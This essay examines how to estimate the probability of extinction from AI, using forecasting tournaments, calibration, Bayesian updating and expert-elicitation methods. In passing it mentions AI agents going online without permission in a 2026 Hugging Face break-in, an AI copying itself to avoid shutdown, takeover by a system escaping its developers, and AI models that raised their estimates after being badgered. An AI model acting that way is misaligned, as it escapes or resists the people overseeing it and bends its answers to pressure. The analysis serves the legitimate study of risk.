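The lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Pinker mentions that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out by 2100. That is more than a thousand times the public's second answer. Humans are more numerous and adaptable than most mammals, but they also have nuclear weapons, which add to their risk. The second answer is almost certainly too low, so the experiment shows that people without a settled view can be wrong by a huge factor, at least on the low side.

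The surveys differed in both format and examples, so we can't tell from the result which difference mattered. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader suggested testing percentages with very small examples against odds with ordinary ones, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters than on the public, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The critic who had raised the issue agreed, but said an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still matter a lot. Nobody in the discussion knew of an experiment on either group.

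A person can also give a high probability out of misplaced modesty. titotal imagines someone who knows nothing about volcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5 percent, because being 99 percent confident that it won't happen would seem arrogant. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the guess is about 700 times too high. Someone who knows little about a danger has reason to be unsure of its probability, but most disasters one can imagine are very improbable.

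Breaking a question into steps can lead to the opposite error. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed that Trump faced six hurdles and had a 50 percent chance of clearing each, which gives 1.6 percent. But the hurdles were not independent, because a candidate strong enough to clear the first few was likely to clear the rest. A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps needed for an AI takeover can make the same mistake, because a system capable enough to escape its developers' control would probably be better than average at the later steps.

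### Can anyone measure accuracy at 5 percent?

Forecasters are well calibrated at 5 percent if about one in twenty of the events they give that chance happens. Out of 100 independent events given a 5 percent chance, about five should occur if the forecasters are right, and about one if the true chance is 1 percent. Treating three or more events as evidence for 5 percent, and fewer as evidence for 1 percent, would give the wrong answer about one time in ten in either case.

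Testing much smaller probabilities takes far more forecasts. The superforecasters in the institute's tournament put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. A well-calibrated forecaster who made a thousand forecasts at that level would see about four of the events happen, while one whose probabilities were ten times too high would probably see none or one. The institute's employee described the forecasting of low probabilities as "very little studied" and said a project on it was under way. Even an excellent record on elections and epidemics would not establish whether the same people are calibrated about extinction.

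Averaging many experts may not remove the error. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in a large set of expert forecasts had very fat tails, meaning that enormous errors were fairly common. His simulations showed that the average of such forecasts may not stabilise as more experts are added, because one extreme answer can still move it. This is a reason to prefer a survey's median to its mean, though the median cannot correct a mistake that most of the experts share.

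### Why the largest estimate on a list is probably too high

Even an expert with no bias towards pessimism will tend to overestimate whichever danger they rate as most likely. Suppose ten dangers each carry a true risk of 0.1 percent, and the expert's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, as often too low as too high. The largest of the ten estimates will typically be about 3 percent, or thirty times the true risk, because it is the one with the greatest upward error.

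Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. Auctions have a similar problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize, and experienced bidders offer less than they think it is worth. A reader can adjust a risk estimate in the same way by moving it towards the risk from a typical danger. If x is the logarithm of the estimate and m is the logarithm of the typical risk, the adjusted value is

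m + s² / (s² + e²) × (x − m)

where s measures how much the true risks differ from one another and e measures the size of the errors, both on the logarithmic scale. With no error, the estimate stays where it is. With very large errors, it falls almost all the way to the typical risk.

The table applies this to an estimate of 5 percent, assuming that true risks typically differ from the middle value by a factor of ten.

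| Typical error in the estimates | If a typical danger carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 | If a typical danger carries a risk of 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Factor of 10 | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| Factor of 100 | 0.2% | 0.0009% |

Ord's margin of error, a factor of three, corresponds roughly to the first row. A reader who accepts that margin should cut a 5 percent estimate by about half if typical dangers are fairly serious, and by much more if they are not. In some surveys, experts disagree by factors of a hundred or more, which suggests that Ord's margin is too narrow.

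The curse also favours poorly understood dangers. Astronomers can count asteroids, so their estimates cannot go far wrong. Estimates of the risk from AI have no similar check, so they are more likely to land at the top of a table, or at the bottom, where they are overlooked.

The size of the correction depends on numbers that nobody knows, above all the risk from a typical danger. The correction also treats AI as a random pick from a pool of dangers. Someone with specific reasons to think AI is more dangerous than most, such as its ability to copy itself and adapt, should move the 5 percent estimate towards a value higher than the typical risk. This still means lowering the estimate somewhat, unless it already allows for the error.

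### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants comprised 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who co-wrote an account of it with the institute. They exchanged arguments and could earn money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that persuaded others. The table gives their median forecasts for the period to 2100. The XPT, like the institute's later surveys, defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

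| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The two groups hardly persuaded each other. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for germs and nuclear weapons, although these dangers have little in common. This suggests that the estimates partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, and that an expert who is wrong about one danger may be wrong in the same direction about the others.

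Both groups were unusual. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, against 19 percent of the superforecasters. A commenter suspected that specialists who choose to spend months debating the end of the world are especially open to unorthodox ideas. The institute found that participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risk estimates, but this skill may only show that they understood the group well.

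### What happened to the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well. Both did far better than the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

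The groups did differ on AI. The table shows the chance each group gave to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The first three rows are standard tests of language models, and the last is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result that AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio in the experts' favour |
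|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four results are far from independent, because the same improvement in language models lies behind all of them. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but the true ratio is probably nearer to the figures for single results in the last column. On green technology the superforecasters came closer, although both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 4.50 and the experts 3.50.

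So overall accuracy favours neither side. The institute also found almost no correlation between individuals' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk. A reader might still give the experts more weight on AI in particular. With equal weights, the two groups' extinction figures average 1.7 percent, and weighting the experts 3.7 to 1 raises that to 2.4 percent. But this assumes that being right about the speed of AI makes someone a better judge of its dangers, and the tournament provides no evidence for that.

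One commenter noted that several forecasters with outstanding results in a separate contest, including the group Samotsvety and the Metaculus community, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. But the commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that friends in the same community influence one another, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

### Pinker and Alexander

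In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI. Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker declined but published an open letter, and Alexander replied with a letter that used the argument from failed predictions against him. Alexander writes that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, when he pointed to simple questions that language models still got wrong. Later models answered such questions easily, and an OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

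Pinker has admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on his letter by IT之家. He still thinks people overstate the danger of extinction, but he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously.

Alexander's reply works against anyone who thinks only pessimists make bad predictions. It doesn't show that Pinker is wrong about extinction, because his main reasons concern what goals AI systems will have and whether people will test them before giving them power. A sceptic could have foreseen every advance since 2019 and still find those reasons convincing.

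Recht doubts that correct predictions of AI progress deserve much credit. Companies are spending trillions of dollars to build what the forecasters describe, so he calls such scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". This point has some merit, but it also weakens his comparison with Ehrlich, because the famines Ehrlich predicted had no comparable investment behind them.

Pinker (2026) continued the exchange in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He examines *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that Alexander helped to write, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker notes that 2027, which the forecasters considered the most likely year, was then only weeks away, although he acknowledges that their median dates were later. If 2027 and 2030 pass without the predicted events, critics can add the scenario to their lists. Their failure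 to occur would count against the forecasters' timing, but only modestly against an undated risk of one in five.

### Experts and sceptics after eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute studied why informed people disagree so much about AI. It recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. It found the concerned group through effective altruists and the staff of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

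At the start, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.10 percent. By the end, the concerned group had moved to 20 percent and the sceptics to 0.12 percent, and many participants did not attribute the change to anything they had heard. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they still disagreed.

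Both the concerned participants and the sceptics gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically important fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. The sceptics also thought it would remain hard to kill everyone, and expected society to respond better to the danger.

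The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. Much of the dispute about 2100 is therefore about timing, and a sceptic's 0.12 percent does not mean they expect AI to be safe.

The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and was readier to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader commenting on the study suggested that this difference comes from the positions themselves, because a sceptic can point to history, whereas anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen. Another reader accepted this but answered that long arguments about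 the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is weak.

That reply would be stronger if superforecasters had a good record of forecasting new technology over decades. Their record covers questions that resolve within about two years, and on AI they have mostly predicted too little change. The point about long arguments still holds, because each extra step could be wrong.

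The participants also looked for questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics wanted such a demonstration rather than more theory, and the concerned group would worry less if years of progress produced none. But the institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face should probably change the sceptics' views a little, although the question did not cover it.

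## How should a forecaster combine these considerations?

Two people can start with the same 5 percent estimate of existential risk, see the same decades pass without a disaster, and reasonably end up with different estimates.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new technology is harmless, a 40 percent chance that it is dangerous and causes smaller disasters first, and a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous but has caused no disasters so far, either because a catastrophe would be abrupt or because the danger has not started yet. In either dangerous case, the technology has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, and all of that risk is still to come. The starting risk of extinction is therefore half of 10 percent, or 5 percent.

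If the technology causes smaller disasters first, there should have been two by now on average. If they occur independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−2), or about 0.135. Under each of the other two hypotheses, that chance is 1. The forecaster multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the chance of seeing no disasters under it, then scales the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

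| Hypothesis (illustration only) | Belief at the start | Chance of no disaster so far | Belief if there was none | Belief if there was one or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 50% | 1 | 76% | 0% |
| Dangerous, with smaller disasters first | 40% | 0.135 | 8% | 100% |
| Dangerous, but abrupt or not yet active | 10% | 1 | 15% | 0% |
| Resulting risk of extinction | 5% | | 2.4% | 10% |

The lack of disasters so far cuts the estimated risk by about half. It also raises the probability of the abrupt or delayed danger from 10 to 15 percent, because that hypothesis fits the record as well as the hypothesis that there is no danger. So the forecaster should worry less overall, but should also think that any danger would probably come without warning.

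A second forecaster assigns a 10 percent probability to danger that smaller disasters would precede and 40 percent to the abrupt or delayed kind. The starting risk is again 5 percent, but the same record lowers it only to about 4.5 percent. The two forecasters agree about the facts and the arithmetic. They differ only in how strongly they expected smaller disasters to come first, which determines how much the absence of those disasters should lower their estimates.

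More quiet years would not make the two forecasters agree. Even if the record completely ruled out the hypothesis with smaller disasters, the first forecaster would still put the risk at 1.7 percent and the second at 4.4 percent. Separating abrupt danger from danger that has not started could help. Suppose the first forecaster gives each of these a probability of 5 percent, and the technology then reaches the abilities that would start the delayed danger. If two more disasters would be expected under both the delayed-danger hypothesis and the original hypothesis with smaller disasters, but none occurs, the first forecaster's estimate of the risk falls to about 1.1 percent.

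### Stating the expected warnings in advance

If a smaller disaster does happen, the first forecaster should put the risk at 10 percent, because only one of the three hypotheses allows for such a disaster. That assumption is too strict, because harmless technologies also cause accidents. If the other two hypotheses each gave a 5 percent chance of a smaller disaster, the risk would rise to 9.3 percent instead of 10.

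Before looking at the record, a forecaster should expect it to leave their estimate unchanged on average. The first forecaster has a 65 percent chance of moving down to 2.4 percent and a 35 percent chance of moving up to 10 percent, which average to 5 percent. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general rule that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other. For the second forecaster, a quiet record is 91 percent likely and would lower the estimate by half a percentage point, while a disaster is 9 percent likely and would raise it by five points.

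A theory that treats both disasters and their absence as signs of the same danger breaks this rule. If every possible outcome would raise the estimate, the estimate is already too low. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described trials with this flaw. Judges took a prisoner's fear as proof of guilt, but also calm, because witches supposedly pretended to be innocent.

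In a subtler case, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, warned Congress in 1942 that Japanese Americans might commit sabotage. There had been none so far, which he said convinced him that the attacks were timed for later, like Pearl Harbor. Part of his reasoning was sound, because a lack of sabotage does favour a coordinated plan over scattered attacks, just as the quiet record in the example favours abrupt danger over danger with warnings. But it also favours no plan at all, so it should have lowered his overall estimate of the risk of sabotage.

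In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Shapira interviewed the economist Noah Smith, who thinks incidents of rogue AI lower p(doom). This view is coherent because disasters can prompt governments to act, but anyone who holds it has to treat years without such incidents as mildly bad news.

Forecasters can best avoid reinterpreting the record afterwards by writing down the warnings they expect before the period begins. They should specify what kind of event would count, how large it must be, by when it should happen, and how probable it is under each hypothesis.

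The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was one of several incidents in which AI agents went online without permission and did things nobody had approved, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). People who were already worried about AI can call these incidents the first warnings, while others can point out that nobody was hurt. But if a forecaster had written in 2025 that such an incident was 60 percent likely by the end of 2026 if AI was dangerous and 20 percent likely if it was not, they would now have to triple their odds that AI is dangerous, whatever they would have preferred to conclude.

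### When the argument may be wrong

The 10 percent chance of extinction in the example would itself have to come from an argument, and the argument could contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if its reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

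P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts a risk at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The reader should then put the risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

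Flaws are at least that common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though they know a mistake can kill.

Arguments can also fail because the model or theory behind them is wrong, even when the arithmetic is right. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

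A longer argument is more likely to contain a mistake. One safety analysis for the Brookhaven collider used about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion a year. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the analysis would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing a mistake, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to rule out.

Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong raises a tiny estimate, because almost any other figure would be higher, and lowers an estimate close to certainty. An estimate of 5 percent can move either way, depending on the risk the forecaster would assign without the argument. The first row of the table is the example from *Probing the Improbable*, and the other rows use invented numbers.

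| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 5% | 40% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 5% | 40% | 15% | 9% |
| 90% | 40% | 5% | 56% |

Ord and his co-authors thought the correction hardly matters for moderately high risks, where it might turn 10 percent into 10.001 percent. The correction is that small when the argument behind the estimate is almost certainly sound, but few people would call any argument about AI almost certainly sound.

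The correction applies to sceptics too. Extending a power law with an exponent of 1 gives about a 1 in 17 million chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. But if there is a 10 percent chance that this law does not hold for AI, and the risk of catastrophe in that case is 2 percent, the overall risk is 0.2 percent, about 34,000 times as high. A sceptic defending the lower figure has to be almost certain that the law, with that exponent, holds for AI.

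A second argument helps if it does not depend on the first. One study of the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to fear black holes, each of which would still apply if the ones before it failed. Ord and his co-authors also recommend checking whether an estimate implies a pattern of smaller disasters that fits the record, as in the three-hypothesis example.

### Is a bad number better than none?

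The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can fill in such formulas well enough to guide governments. They argued this in 2024 in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In October 2026 they reissued the essay and wrote in a new preface that today's estimates are "no more rigorous" than the old ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from the usual reference classes, such as extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no theory for calculating the risk, as there is for asteroids.

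That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

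They also argue that track records cannot show whom to trust. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another is equally good but never goes below 1 percent. On one standard scoring rule, comparing their scores across events of every probability would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. But checking only the events that the second forecaster put at 1 percent would take about 2,000 of them, because about 10 would happen instead of the expected 20. The error is therefore hard to detect, but it can be done. Their stronger objection is that skill at forecasting ordinary rare events may not carry over to extinction.

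Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and should not restrict AI development. A commenter on their essay asked why policies should not also have to work if the risk is high. The objection is fair because not knowing a risk doesn't justify treating it as close to zero any more than it justifies treating it as 10 percent.

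Their objection does not extend to biological risks, for which AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* accepts weighing probabilities against costs. The essay cites a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory germ killing 50 to 80 million people and estimated that preparing for one would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. A reader who accepts both essays could still roughly estimate the risk from AI-assisted pandemics and refuse only to put a number on the risk of an AI takeover.

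Scott Alexander defends assigning numerical probabilities to one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten. An expert who calls something "unlikely" has already given a probability, though one as vague as Fermi's "remote possibility". Alexander adds that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent. Most people find that absurd, which he takes as a sign that they do know something, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world. The 50 percent figure is doubtful, since it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that one-off events can have probabilities, but they object to basing policy on the ones given for AI existential risk.

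Governments that refuse to estimate the risk of extinction still act on an implicit estimate. Suppose a government could spend 100 billion dollars on a measure that would remove a tenth of the risk, and suppose it values each of 8 billion lives at a million dollars. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above about 1 in 8,000. If the government accepts these figures but refuses to pay, it is acting as if the risk were lower.

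This decision is the same whether the risk is 1 or 10 percent, so a range is enough. Seth Baum argues in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that a risk estimate arguably matters only when it affects a decision. An action with no downside is worth taking at any level of risk. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, add that policymakers sometimes need to know only which of two dangers is more probable. They also warn that an overconfident number can lead to worse results than no number.

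In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani denies that decisions need probabilities. He would have people propose actions, criticise them, and choose the one that best survives the criticism. But as soon as a critic says that a measure costs too much for such a remote danger, the others have to discuss how probable the danger is.

Disagreement among experts is a good reason to distrust any single figure, but a much weaker reason to give up on a range. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". Yet she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than those who give higher figures, which she could hardly say without a rough estimate of her own.

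### Getting better estimates from experts

The quality of expert opinions also depends on how a researcher collects and combines them. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. Every source they reviewed on AI relied at least partly on opinion. They also informally rated ten estimation methods and found none clearly best overall. The table gives their ratings for the methods based on people's judgement.

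| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey average | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted average, including superforecasting | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi or IDEA | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction market | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

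In a Delphi study, such as the MIT survey of AI risks, experts answer in rounds and see only an anonymous summary of the others' answers and reasons. The aim is to move towards agreement, which can put pressure on people with unusual views. The newer IDEA method (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) does not aim for agreement. Participants argue with one another directly, then give final anonymous estimates, which the organiser combines.

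Good questioning can help even before a group meets. When David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to dismiss it as impossible. He then challenged them to name a fundamental reason and asked what such a disease would have to be like. After that, only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it in time.

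Weighted averages give more influence to people who do well on questions with known answers. This works well in other fields, but nobody can test an expert on past extinctions, and Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters' accuracy fell significantly for events more than a year away. Nobody could collect a winning bet on extinction, so prediction markets may be more useful for near misses, such as whether a large asteroid will pass closer than the Moon.

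The review recommends wider use of structured elicitation. The method's high rating for rigour seems justified because experts must give reasons that others can check. It does not guarantee agreement, however, since the institute's concerned experts and sceptics barely moved closer together during eight weeks of argument.

Methods that start from data also depend on judgement. Two groups of scientists used the same simple model to estimate the risk that influenza experiments would cause a pandemic, and their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

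Baum noticed that the methods rated highest for quality were generally the hardest to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted this but replied that their field could easily improve on both counts. For example, a few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably. Few of the experts who published estimates reported having had such training.

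### A procedure for one forecaster

A forecaster working alone can still apply most of this in six steps.

1. Fix the outcome and the period. Smith's estimate seemed to jump tenfold, to 10 percent. But his earlier figures were 0.1 percent for extinction and roughly 1 percent for the collapse of civilisation, while the new one covers either, so the size of the jump depends on which outcome one compares.

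2. Start from a base rate, preferably from several reference classes, and write it down before consulting anyone. Smith asked several AI models, which began at about 1.5 percent, and by his own account he "badgered" them until they reached 10 percent. An answer obtained in this way adds little to what the questioner already believed.

3. List the mechanisms that could lead to the outcome, and estimate each one separately. Smith had considered only a superintelligence with its own reasons to kill people, and his estimate rose when he thought about people using AI agents to make a virus. An accurate total can also mislead people who ignore the mechanisms behind it. Harford retells the story of a computer maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously asked whether it would come from mainframes or laptops.

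If a mechanism has several steps, each expert should multiply their own probabilities before the forecaster combines the results. Suppose one expert gives the two steps of a takeover probabilities of 90 and 1 percent, a second gives 1 and 90 percent, and a third gives 50 and 50 percent. Multiplying the median for each step gives 25 percent, but the median of the experts' own totals is 0.9 percent.

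4. For each mechanism, state how many smaller disasters or near misses should happen, how serious they should be, and by what date. If a mechanism should produce none, say so now, and accept that quiet years will not count in its favour.

5. When the date comes, update on what happened and on what did not. Then allow for the chance that the argument behind each estimate is wrong, using the formula from *Probing the Improbable*.

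6. Report a range, and say what it depends on. In the example at the start, an honest answer would be 2.4 to 4.5 percent, depending on how far one expected smaller disasters first. Rowe and Beard warn that officials and journalists often reduce a range to its midpoint, or take a wide one to mean that too little is known to justify action. If the upper end stays high after much research, they argue, that is itself a reason to take the danger seriously.
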